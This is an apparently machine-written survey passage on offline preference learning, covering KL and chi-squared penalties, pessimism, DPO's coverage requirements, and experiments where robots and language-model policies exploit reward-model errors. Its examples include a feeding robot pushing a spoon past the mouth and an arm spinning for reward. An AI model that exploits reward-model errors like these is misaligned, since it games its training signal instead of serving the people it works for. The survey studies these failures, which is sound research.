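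A policy trained on offline preferences can turn out badly because the data lacked the necessary information or because the algorithm used the data poorly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, examine these two causes in language models, whose answers can get worse during training while their reward-model scores keep rising. They conclude that the problem comes partly from standard algorithms.

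A simplified version of an example from their proofs shows how both problems can occur together. A prompt has one common answer, which is worth half a point and makes up half of the data. Two rare answers each make up 1/(2*n*) of the data, where *n* is the number of comparisons. One is worth 1 point and the other nothing, but the two candidate rewards disagree about which. There is at least a 6% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and then both rewards fit equally well. In that case, no algorithm has the information to reliably find the good rare answer, and choosing the common one falls half a point short of the best. An algorithm that gambles on the wrong rare answer gets nothing, so it loses another half a point that it could have kept by choosing the common one.

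Developers usually discourage such gambles with a KL penalty, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler, which grows as the new policy π moves away from the policy μ that wrote the answers in the data. Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty. Apart from constants, the two penalties are

$$\text{KL: } \;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\ln \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\right] \qquad\qquad \text{chi-squared: } \;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\right]$$

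where *x* is the prompt and *a* the answer. Suppose an answer makes up one in 10,000 of the data and the new policy gives it 10% of the time. The KL penalty is only about 0.6, while the chi-squared one is about 101.

The chi-squared quantity is a better guide to the danger. Suppose the reward model overrates that answer by 1 point and is right about everything else. Its mean squared error on the data is then only 0.0001, but its average error on the new policy's answers is 0.1. A standard inequality limits the new policy's average error to the square root of the chi-squared quantity times the mean squared error on the data, and the KL penalty gives no comparable limit. Here the chi-squared limit is √(101 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.1, almost exactly the actual error.

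The logarithm also lets a KL-penalised policy move far from the data. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to about 22,000 (*e*¹⁰) times as common as it is in the data. Under a chi-squared penalty, the limit is about 11 times, ignoring a constant factor.

The resulting algorithm, χPO, changes one line of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It replaces the logarithm of π/μ with π/μ plus its logarithm. Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can compete with any policy that the data cover well. In their full example, with *n* comparisons, DPO's loss shrinks no faster than 1/log *n* even with the best penalty weight, while χPO's shrinks like 1/√*n*. Ignoring constants, those are 0.11 and 0.01 for 10,000 comparisons.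 But Huang and colleagues do not know how to find the best penalty weight from the data.

In a test on summarising text, χPO had a win rate of 56.5% and DPO 55.8% with a standard penalty weight and one pass through the data. The difference was within the margin of error. With a penalty ten times weaker and four passes, χPO's win rate fell to 51.6% and DPO's to 0.5%. χPO therefore avoided DPO's collapse, but its best result was hardly better than DPO's.

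The chi-squared penalty does not account for features that routes share. In the courier example, the penalty is infinite for both the playground and canal paths, so the robot would keep to the two roads even when the user's dislike of noise was enough to rank the canal path first.

### When the set of rewards leaves out the true one

Pessimism protects only against possibilities that the makers included. If they leave out playgrounds, the playground path's worst-case lead rises from −5.9 to 1.1, level with the canal path's, and FREEHAND may choose it. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026), for example, allows for an imperfect class of candidates by setting its threshold so that the confidence set is likely to contain the truth or the best approximation in the class. But if every candidate in the class leaves out playgrounds, the best approximation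 does too.

The makers can respond by widening the class, but each feature they add can make the robot more cautious. If they add route length, for example, they can no longer rank the canal path, so the robot goes back to the main road and loses the point it had gained. The makers have to judge which features the user might care about, because they can't determine this from the comparisons.

For neural networks, nobody can list all the reward functions that fit the data, so developers have to approximate. Many train several reward models and lower the score where the models' predictions differ. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for a single model that predicts a distribution of rewards, from which developers can calculate a cautious score. With either method, how cautious the policy is depends on how accurate the uncertainty estimate is.

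### When the reference is unsafe

A guarantee that the new policy will be at least as good as the reference does little good if the reference is bad. Suppose the makers used the playground path as the reference in FREEHAND, perhaps because an older robot went that way. The playground path's lead over itself is zero under every reward. The main road's worst-case lead is −6, because some consistent reward gives the main road −4 and the playground path 2. FREEHAND would therefore cross the playground on every delivery, and the guarantee would still hold because the new policy is exactly as good as the reference.

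Using the recorded runs avoids this, because the comparisons contain information about them. But the recorded behaviour may itself be flawed. If the robot blocks a wheelchair ramp on every run, the harm cancels out of every comparison, and a new policy that still blocks the ramp can satisfy the guarantee. Wang and Zhou, like other researchers, use the term "safe policy improvement" for a guarantee that a new policy does no worse than the behaviour policy, whether or not the behaviour policy was safe.

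### When the familiar options disappear

Pessimism works best when the agent can fall back on something the data cover. Suppose roadworks close both the main road and the back street. With separate scores, the playground and canal paths have the same worst case, so FREEHAND has no basis for choosing the user's favourite route over the one the user would most want to avoid. The recordings also contain no runs in which the robot stayed at the depot, so the reward for that sensible option is unknown too. The makers would have to decide separately that refusing a delivery is acceptable.

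*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) constructs a similar failure in choosing among a language model's answers. Pessimism scores two candidate answers zero and so cannot return a good one. Shared features can break such ties, and the courier would still take the canal path if features were shared.

### Good behaviour from the wrong reward

Pessimism helps explain Shin and colleagues' finding that a policy can do well without a useful reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained policies on recordings after replacing the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards with the sign reversed. One task was to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward quickly without falling. Policies trained on the wrong rewards often did better than the recorded agents, and sometimes better than policies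 trained on the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents across several benchmarks and found the effect with several algorithms.

The paper's example is a small grid that contains a key and some lava. The recordings end early when the agent touches the lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic algorithm gives a low value to whatever follows the end of a recording, so it favours behaviour that stays within the data for a long time. In this grid, that means going to the key, even if the reward encourages the opposite. Copying the recorded agent fails because an action common in the data can still lead to a dead end.

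Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi; \tilde r) \quad \text{subject to } \pi \text{ staying within the support of the data}$$

where *r̃* is the reward it receives, right or wrong. If every policy that can stay within the data is good, the result will be good whatever *r̃* is. They also prove that if the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them, the trained policy will very probably visit only safe states. In a preliminary test, they deleted every unsafe step from a set of recordings and trained ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The resulting policies generally kept violations low, except on tasks that involved moving in circles. Closing both roads would break the second condition for the courier, because no policy could make the delivery and stay within the data.

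The effect disappears when there are both good and bad ways to stay within the data. Every recording of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, lasts 1,000 steps, so length doesn't indicate quality. Policies trained on the wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded agents or policies trained to copy them. They also did worse than policies trained on the true reward when the recordings pooled many stages of an agent's training. Li and colleagues conclude that more varied data can hurt if the reward is poor. The courier's makers would face the same trade-off. Recording runs on all four routes would let them learn the user's preferences about each, but pessimism would no longer keep the robot off the playground if they got those preferences wrong.

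The bias in the data can also work against the user. An algorithm restricted to the courier's recordings will never take the canal path, even with a perfect reward.

Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as well as the right one, to see how much of a policy's success comes from the reward. The courier's makers could do this by reversing all the user's answers. The robot would switch from the main road to the back street but still keep off the playground, so avoiding the playground is not evidence that it learned anything about what the user wants.

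## How reward models behave on states missing from their data

The courier's reward model has so few weights that its makers can work out by hand how it will score the playground. Most reward models are neural networks with thousands of weights or more. A network scores every state, including states unlike anything in its data, and its scores for those unfamiliar states are hard to predict. Researchers usually find out by training a policy on the reward model and watching which states it visits.

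Most of these experiments take place in simulation, where the researchers know the true reward and use it to score the trained policy. Software answers the comparisons in place of a person. Few experiments come close to a clean test of coverage, which would change only the recorded behaviour and keep the number of comparisons, the judge and the learning algorithms the same.

### What a beginner's games leave out

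In an early test of this kind in 2017, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons while the agent could barely play Pong. They used about 5,500 simulated answers, as many as with their normal method. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to the endless rallies.

Their explanation is that the agent reaches different states as it learns, so a reward model fitted to early clips captures only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses many points and wins few, so the early clips probably showed plenty of losing and little winning. The test comes fairly close to isolating the effect of coverage because it mainly changed when the clips were recorded, although each result averages only three runs. But the early clips lacked states that a skilled player reaches, whereas the courier's recordings lack states that a skilled agent avoids.

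A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) named poor coverage as one of two main obstacles to learning from comparisons in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. If an agent explores at random and sees few kinds of situation, its clips look alike and the judge can convey little by choosing between them. They addressed this by starting the agent off with recordings of a person playing.

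The experiment compared agents with and without the recordings on nine Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require a lot of exploration, agents without the recordings made no progress even with 6,800 comparisons. In Hero, extra comparisons did not help until the agent had the recordings. In Q\*bert, an agent with the recordings and about 1,100 comparisons beat one with 6,800 comparisons and no recordings. These results fit the idea that more comparisons of the same kind of behaviour add little. However, the agents with recordings also learned to play by imitating them, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from a better reward model.

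### Training a new agent on an old reward

Researchers often judge a reward model by the agent that trained alongside it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argue in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that this can hide faults, because that agent supplied the clips for human feedback and so may never enter the states where the reward model is wrong. They therefore freeze the reward model and train a new agent on it from scratch. They call the original agent the sampler and the new one the relearner.

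McKinney and colleagues ran their main experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. Every reward model learned from 2,000 simulated comparisons of 50-step clips. The researchers varied how long the sampler trained between batches of comparisons, so its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each total, they trained ten reward models and then five new agents on each model. Longer sampler training made the samplers better but the new agents worse.

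Example datasets from the shortest and longest training suggest a reason. The clips came mostly from fast, efficient running after 8 million steps of training, but were spread more evenly between poor and good behaviour after 1 million. A new agent begins by flailing, and the 8-million-step dataset contains few comparisons that distinguish flailing from a clumsy first step. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the reward model overfitted to good running and so guided the new agent poorly.

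Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a clean test, because the number of comparisons was fixed and a shortage of labels cannot explain the difference. The result also agrees with the arithmetic for the courier, where further training for speed meant the makers needed 7.7 times as many comparisons. But the experiment does not show whether the harm came from states that were missing altogether or had only become rare. It also did not test an agent trained for another goal, since the sampler was learning the reward that the judge wanted.

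Longer training did not noticeably harm the new agents in a simpler setting, a grid of 100 cells where the agent earns 10 points for reaching one corner. The learned reward drifted away from the true one after 400,000 steps, but the new agents still found the corner. McKinney and colleagues think such a small grid leaves little room for partial failure, because the sampler either finds the best route each time or explores so little that learning fails completely.

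### False peaks and ensembles

McKinney and colleagues studied the missing states directly in a larger grid of 20 by 20 cells. A wall with a gap two cells wide separates an inside room from an outside room, and the true reward favours staying inside. The sampler usually stays inside, so the judge sees little of the outside room and the comparisons hardly constrain the network's scores there. The network sometimes gives an outside cell a higher score than any inside cell. McKinney and colleagues call these falsely high scores "reward delusions". A new agent trained on such a reward may leave the inside room to reach those cells.

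When the reward model was a single network, some new agents did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost no reward. McKinney and colleagues then tried an ensemble, averaging the scores of five networks trained on different random samples of the comparisons. With the ensemble, every new agent did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers themselves changed little, so anyone who looked only at them would have missed the improvement.

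Averaging networks helps because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose a network's errors in 200 cells outside the data were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest error would be about 2.7 on average. Averaging five independent networks would reduce the standard deviation to 1/√5, or about 0.45, and the highest error to about 1.2, so fewer cells outside the data would wrongly score above those inside it. Real networks share training data and a design, so their errors are less independent and averaging removes less of them.

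This kind of ensemble is not pessimistic, because it does not lower a score when its networks disagree. The networks can also agree about a situation that is missing from the data. Suppose the courier's makers trained five linear reward models on different samples of the comparisons between the main road and the back street, each with a small penalty on large weights. The weights for noise would differ slightly, but the playground weight would be exactly zero in all five models, so none would lower a route's score for crossing the playground. Agreement within an ensemble is therefore weak evidence that the data cover a situation.

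McKinney and colleagues also warn that their environments and rewards were simple, and that measures that helped there, such as ensembles and shorter training for the sampler, may not help at larger scale.

### High accuracy and bad behaviour

A standard check on a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons held out from training. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show how little this check can reveal. They used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target with the robot's arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

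Tien and colleagues recorded varied runs of an expert policy by replacing its actions with random ones at rates from 0% to 100%. They trained each reward model on all 52,326 possible pairs of 324 runs and tested it on pairs from 60 other runs. Then they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
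|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

On all three tasks, the learned reward scored the worse policy higher than the better one. The training algorithm had therefore found behaviour that the reward model rated highly, as it was meant to, and the fault was in the reward model.

The feeding robot shows how a model can be accurate on the recordings and badly wrong elsewhere. Let *x* be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, with negative numbers in front of the face and positive numbers behind it. One part of the true reward is −|*x*|, which is highest at the mouth. The learned reward behaved more like *x*:

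| Position of the spoon | True score, −\|*x*\| | Learned score, *x* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind | −10 | 10 |

The two formulas agree everywhere in front of the face. Most of the recorded runs approached from there, and very few went behind the head. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the mouth and then past it, because the learned reward kept rising.

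The reaching robot failed in a different way. In its recordings, faster arm movements coincided with slightly higher reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This weight made little difference to the score at recorded speeds, but the trained robot folded its arm and spun it so fast that the weight produced a large score.

These failures cannot be attributed to coverage alone. The recordings ranged from expert to random behaviour, so they were more varied than a skilled agent's runs would have been, and Tien and colleagues found several other causes. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, drastically improved the reaching robot's performance. Mistakes and randomness in the judge's answers made the trained policies worse. In one comparison, the feeding robot succeeded 97% of the time when its reward model received all the relevant facts, but only 4% when some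 of them, such as how much food had reached the mouth, were hidden. For the scratching robot, neither more comparisons nor a larger network was enough, but performance rose sharply when the reward model received an extra input indicating whether the robot had just made a proper scratch.

Their best evidence about missing states comes from a measure called EPIC. It calculates the distance between two rewards over a chosen set of states, after removing differences in scale and other differences that cannot change which policy is best. Tien and colleagues measured each learned reward's distance from the true one twice, over the recorded states and over the states that the new policy visited during training:

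| Reward model | Distance on recorded states | Distance on states visited in training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Feeding, exact answers | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Feeding, noisy answers | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The larger network was closer than the smaller one to the true reward on the recorded states, but further from it on the states that mattered for the new policy. The same was true of the reward model trained on noisy answers, compared with the one trained on exact answers. In both cases, someone who chose between the two models by testing them on the recorded states would have picked the worse one for the new policy.

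Tien and colleagues tried two remedies. The first penalised the policy for leaving the recorded states, using a second network trained to tell recorded behaviour from new behaviour. This made the results worse, apparently because the policy could exploit errors in the second network as well. The second remedy was to collect more comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old recordings, and updated the reward model. The reward model's test error was very low, but the policy still behaved poorly. They describe this as a preliminary test, and more rounds might have worked, but the result is a reason to doubt that adding the new policy's states to the data will always be enough.

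Tien and colleagues had more success with HalfCheetah. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward scored a poor policy above the expert, but with 7,140 or more, it scored the expert about as high as the poor policy or higher. They attribute this success to the task's simple reward, which depends mostly on forward speed. Their recordings were also far more varied than the ones that failed in McKinney and colleagues' experiment, but the numbers of comparisons differed too, so the contrast only suggests that variety helped.

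### When a small error allows a large loss

The courier example shows how a reward model can pass an accuracy test and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose one recorded run in 1,000 does cross the playground, and the canal path is closed. A reward model scores both roads correctly but gives the playground path 1.5 points instead of −5. A robot trained on this reward crosses the playground on every delivery and earns 6 points less each time than it would on the main road.

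The model's average error over the recorded runs is only 6.5/1,000, or 0.0065 points. About 0.2% of random pairs compare a playground run with a run on one of the roads. The model orders all of these pairs wrongly, but this lowers its overall accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

A small average error does guarantee a small loss if every option is common enough in the data. Let ε be the average size of the error over the recorded runs, and let *p* be the share of runs that take the least common route. If *a*\* is the best route, *â* is the one the robot chooses and *e* is the model's error on a route, then

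$$R^*(a^*) - R^*(\hat a) \;\le\; |e(a^*)| + |e(\hat a)| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{p}$$

The first inequality holds because the robot chooses *â* only if the model scores it at least as high as *a*\*. The second holds because each of the two errors counts for at least *p* in the average. In the example, ε/*p* is 6.5, slightly more than the actual loss of 6. To be sure of losing no more than 0.1 points per delivery, the makers would need an average error of 0.0001 or less. If *p* is zero, as it was in the original recordings, even an average error of zero puts no limit on the loss.

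Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough expected error on the data distribution guarantees low regret. But they also prove that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a policy trained on the learned reward can have high regret. They show that similar problems persist when developers penalise the new policy for moving away from an old one.

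### Few comparisons can be enough on varied recordings

Reward models can work outside the behaviour they were trained on. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) develops the approach that used recordings of random journeys to teach a robot to circle. In a small maze, a policy trained on a reward learned from only 15 comparisons did nearly as well as one trained with the true reward for each of a million recorded steps.

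In a larger maze, 25 comparisons were enough to teach a robot to take a longer route around an area its supervisor wanted it to avoid. Shin and colleagues also trained a policy to balance a pole on a cart, using recordings of 1,000 random runs. The pole stayed balanced for an average of 23 out of 200 steps in the recordings and for 111 under the new policy. They used the same recordings to train another policy to swing the pole in circles.

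These successes are compatible with the failures above because the recordings were varied. The robot in the larger maze had travelled between random places, so its data would have included journeys both through and around the forbidden area. If the robot had already avoided that area, the supervisor would have had no journeys through it to compare with the others.

Shin et al. also trained their policies with offline algorithms, which tend to stay close to recorded behaviour, whereas McKinney et al. and Tien et al. let new agents explore freely. Those agents therefore had more opportunity to find states that the reward model overrated.

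A policy can do well on some benchmarks even when every reward is set to zero, so Shin and colleagues looked for tasks on which the reward matters. Replacing the true rewards with zeros cut the score from 104 to 55 in one maze and from 135 to 35 in another. They concluded that datasets of random or multi-task behaviour are best suited to learning rewards. Their most convincing successes therefore come from data with unusually good coverage. These results show that a few labels can be enough with such data, but they are much weaker evidence about recordings of a single skilled agent.

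### Robot reward models that overlook failures

More recent reward models are meant to work for many robots and tasks. They take a video of a robot and a written instruction, and score how well the robot is doing. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three of them:

- ReWind learns from successful demonstrations. Its target score for each frame is the fraction of the video that has passed, so a frame halfway through should score ½. It also learns to give zero to artificial failures, which its developers make by shuffling or altering successful videos.
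- GVL prompts a vision-language model, a general model that handles both images and text, to analyse the frames and then score them. Tian and colleagues used GPT-5.
- Dopamine is a vision-language model with further training on automatically generated labels of progress.

The test videos came from RoboArena, a benchmark in which evaluators at different sites run several robot policies on the same task and score each run from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues checked how often each reward model ranked two runs in the same order as the human evaluator. Random guessing would agree half the time. The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard.

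The models often gave scores that were too high. In one video, recorded by Tian and colleagues on their own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The robot hit the bowl with the lid, and all three models still gave high scores. In another video, a robot spilled nuts beside the plate while the scores from GVL and ReWind kept rising.

Tian and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of failures in the training data. Failures on real robots are slow and sometimes dangerous to collect, and people who build public datasets tend to filter them out because they want demonstrations for robots to imitate. ReWind's training target shows how this shortage could lead to generous scores. In a successful video, the target rises steadily whatever the robot touches, so the model can't learn from it that collisions matter. A shuffled video of a success also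 looks quite different from a video of a robot dropping a cup.

The decline across tasks does not by itself show that missing failures are the cause. Using a tool also involves finer movements than picking up a block, and good runs are harder to tell from bad ones, so accuracy might fall even with plenty of failures in the data.

Tian and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test. They added examples of failure to GVL's prompt, without retraining the model:

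| Added to the prompt | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Written descriptions of common failures | Little or none |
| Descriptions and videos of real failures | About 8% better on picking and placing and on pushing and pulling, but no clear gain on tool use |
| Descriptions, videos and a score for each moment of the failure | About 10% better even on pouring and tool use |

The underlying model was the same each time, so the improvement came from the prompt. The moment-by-moment scores added information about human preferences as well as examples of failure. To produce them, Tian and colleagues had GVL score a pair of runs ten times. They kept scores that ranked the two runs as the human evaluator had, and used the scores for the worse run as the example. On the hardest tasks, videos of failures did not help until the model also had scores that people's choices had helped to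 select. The examples came from the same kinds of task as the test, and the experiment covered only one of the three models.

### Whether pretrained models already recognise failure

Tian and colleagues accept that vision-language models' training data from the web already include many failures, such as accidents, breakages and unsafe behaviour. But they argue that these data are a poor substitute for examples that show a robot and indicate how severely people would judge what it did. A model may be able to identify a spill and still fail to lower its score when a robot arm causes a small one.

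Their own experiment partly supports both sides. A written reminder of what usually goes wrong hardly helped, which suggests that general knowledge of failure is not enough. But a few scored examples improved the model without any retraining, so it must already have been able to detect much of what distinguished the bad runs. It may have mainly lacked a standard for how much to penalise them. If so, developers may need careful labels on a modest number of failures more than a huge collection of failures.

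Another explanation is that the models lack information a camera cannot supply, such as force and touch. Tian and colleagues agree that this is a limitation but point out that people judged these runs accurately without that information.

Some researchers would rather improve a model's estimate of its own uncertainty than collect failures on purpose. Tian and colleagues reply that improving this estimate is very hard with successes alone. A developer who wants to know how often a model mistakes a failure for a success needs some failures to test it on. The courier's five reward models illustrate the difficulty. They agreed about the playground because none of them had any data on it.

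### Removing unsafe comparisons

Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, tested the effect of deliberately removing unsafe behaviour from the data. Their method, PreSa, trains a policy without a separate reward model, using comparisons of how well two clips perform a task and labels that mark each clip as safe or unsafe. On eight simulated tasks, they removed every pair in which the preferred clip was unsafe, so unsafe clips remained only in pairs where a safe clip was preferred.

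The average reward fell from 0.41 to 0.05, on a scale that runs roughly from the lowest recorded reward to the highest. The average safety cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77, where anything above 1 counts as unsafe. Gong and colleagues report that their method failed to learn safe behaviour from the filtered data, and conclude that information about reward matters even for unsafe runs. The averages hide a split between tasks, however:

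| Task | Reward, all pairs | Reward, filtered | Cost, all pairs | Cost, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.19 | −0.08 | 0.09 | 5.46 |
| BallCircle | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 5.03 |
| CarCircle | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0.91 | 3.23 |
| CarRun | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DroneRun | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| AntRun | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| DroneCircle | 0.54 | −0.26 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| AntCircle | 0.55 | 0.00 | 3.78 | 0.00 |

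Filtering reduced the reward on every task but pushed the cost above the limit on only three. The cost fell on four others. On three of those four, the cost was near zero and the reward was near or below zero, so some of these policies may have been safe only because they did very little.

The filter also left less data, but that is unlikely to be the main explanation. On BallRun, 60% to 80% of the clips were unsafe, depending on where Gong and colleagues set the limit. If the pairs were random, 36% to 64% of them would have contained two unsafe clips, and the filter should have left at least 400 pairs. In a separate test, PreSa achieved an average reward of 0.42 with only 100 of the original 10,000 pairs. With those 100 pairs, the costs on the three tasks that became unsafe were 1.67, 0.77 and 1.55, far lower than with the filtered data.

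The filter also changed the pattern of the answers. In the original data, an unsafe clip sometimes did the task better than a safe one, and the safety labels showed that speed and safety could conflict. In the filtered data, the preferred clip is always safe. The experiment shows that the choice of pairs matters a great deal. It does not show whether the harm came from losing unsafe behaviour or from the one-sided answers that remained. A skilled agent's recordings leave out unsafe states whichever clip a judge would have preferred, so a closer test would remove every pair containing an unsafe clip and compare the result with an equally large random sample.

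## Missing coverage in language model training

When people compare a language model's answers, they see a tiny sample of what it could write. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt and everything written or done so far. The action is the next response or tool call (an instruction to other software, such as a command to send an email), and the behaviour policy is the model that wrote the compared answers. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) apply these terms in much the same way in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*.

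Human feedback data can leave out some possible answers to a familiar prompt, or whole kinds of situations. For example, people might have judged only conversations, though the model will later run a company's email account.

### How DPO moves probability to answers nobody compared

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the usual goal of maximising reward minus β times a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before preference training. For any reward *r*, the best policy is

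$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference between two rewards. DPO can therefore treat the policy as its own reward model and minimise

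$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_i^{+} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^{+} \mid x_i)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_i^{-} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^{-} \mid x_i)}\right)$$

where people preferred *y*ᵢ⁺ to *y*ᵢ⁻. This loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. It does not depend on what happens to any other answer.

Suppose the courier's makers use a language model to choose routes, and the reference version names the main road nine times as often as the back street. The user compares only those two answers, and the true gap between them is still 1 point. With β = 1 and unlimited comparisons, the loss is lowest when the main road is 9 × *e* ≈ 24.5 times as likely as the back street. Both of these policies meet that condition:

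| Answer | Reference model | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, main road | 89.1% | 95.1% | 9.6% |
| B, back street | 9.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| C, playground path | 0.5% | 0.5% | 90% |
| D, canal path | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% |

Policy 2 sends the robot across the playground on nine out of ten deliveries, and it has the same loss as policy 1.

Several research groups have found that, in practice, DPO often makes the preferred answers less likely as well as the rejected ones. For example, if the preferred answer's probability falls from 20% to 10% and the rejected one's falls from 20% to 1%, the loss improves, but 29 percentage points of probability have moved to answers outside the pair.

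Whether that helps depends on what the answers have in common. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, simulated 100 answers described by 16 shared features and generated comparisons among only 50 of them, which did not include the best answer. DPO made the preferred answers less likely on average and the best answer more likely. Comparisons of two roads can lead a robot to the canal path in a similar way. They also simulated 500 answers with no shared features and compared half of them. DPO again made the uncompared answers more likely on average, but the comparisons gave no information about which of those answers were good.

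### Why online training needs less coverage

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs much better coverage than online reinforcement learning does. They analyse the case in which the reference model wrote the compared answers. DPO needs what they call global coverage, which means that some finite number *C* satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C \quad \text{for every policy } \pi, \text{ prompt } x \text{ and answer } y$$

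One possible policy always writes the answer that the reference model is least likely to write, so *C* must be at least as large as the number of possible answers. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are more than 10²⁵⁵ possible answers that are 50 tokens long. The upper bound on DPO's shortfall grows in proportion to *C*, so it means little for real language models.

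The proof that DPO needs global coverage uses three answers, of which the reference model writes only two. Suppose DPO's implied reward is 0.1 too low for both of those. Comparing them can't reveal the error, because it cancels. But with β = 1, each gets *e*^(−0.1), or about 90.5%, of the probability it should have, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer. With β = 0.1, the third answer gets 63%. Because the reference model never writes that answer, the KL penalty is infinite, and the policy does infinitely badly on the objective DPO was meant to optimize.

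An error in the overall level of the rewards is usually harmless in a separate reward model, but in DPO it changes how much probability the language model assigns to the answers that people compared.

Online training scores the policy's new answers with a reward model fitted to the same comparisons, and calculates the KL penalty from those answers too. If the policy starts writing something the reference model almost never writes, the penalty rises. DPO applies its penalty only through the answers in the dataset, so it lacks this check.

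Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores lie between −*R* and *R*, the online policy's KL distance from the reference model is at most 2*R*/β. The data therefore need to cover only policies within that distance, a condition called local coverage.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that online training would fail on the same three answers without a limit on the score the reward model could give the third. The choice of β matters too, because a KL penalty with a small weight still lets rare answers become thousands of times as common. Some researchers prefer a chi-squared penalty for this reason.

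The same researchers built a hybrid called HyPO, which uses DPO's loss on the human comparisons and calculates the KL penalty on newly written answers. They tested it on summarising online posts with a model of 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the summaries, giving HyPO a win rate of 50.5% and DPO 44.4%. HyPO's KL distance from the reference model was 49, compared with 69 for DPO. Nobody labelled the new answers, so they contained no information about preferences, and the gain must have come from keeping the model closer to its reference. HyPO still did worse than ordinary online training.

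### Whether online training adds information about preferences

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why online training should help at all. They rely on the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that processing data cannot add information about its source. People's judgements enter only once, when the reward model learns from the comparisons. When the reward model scores the policy's new answers, it is predicting from those same judgements.

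Swamy and colleagues prove that, regardless of coverage, online and offline training reach the same solution if training always finds the exact optimum and the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy. This is consistent with the earlier result because the two theorems make different assumptions about the reward model. Song and colleagues limit the reward model's scores but not DPO's implied rewards, and this limit keeps the online policy near its reference.

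Online training nevertheless works better in practice. In a summarisation experiment, Swamy and colleagues gave both methods the same human comparisons, starting model and optimiser. In the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and the worst. The online version's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whether training used all the comparisons or a small fraction of them.

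Both versions used the same kind of penalty, so Swamy and colleagues doubt that DPO's weaker control of the KL distance explains the whole gap. They suggest that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. If so, a network may learn a simple reward accurately from few comparisons, and online training only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

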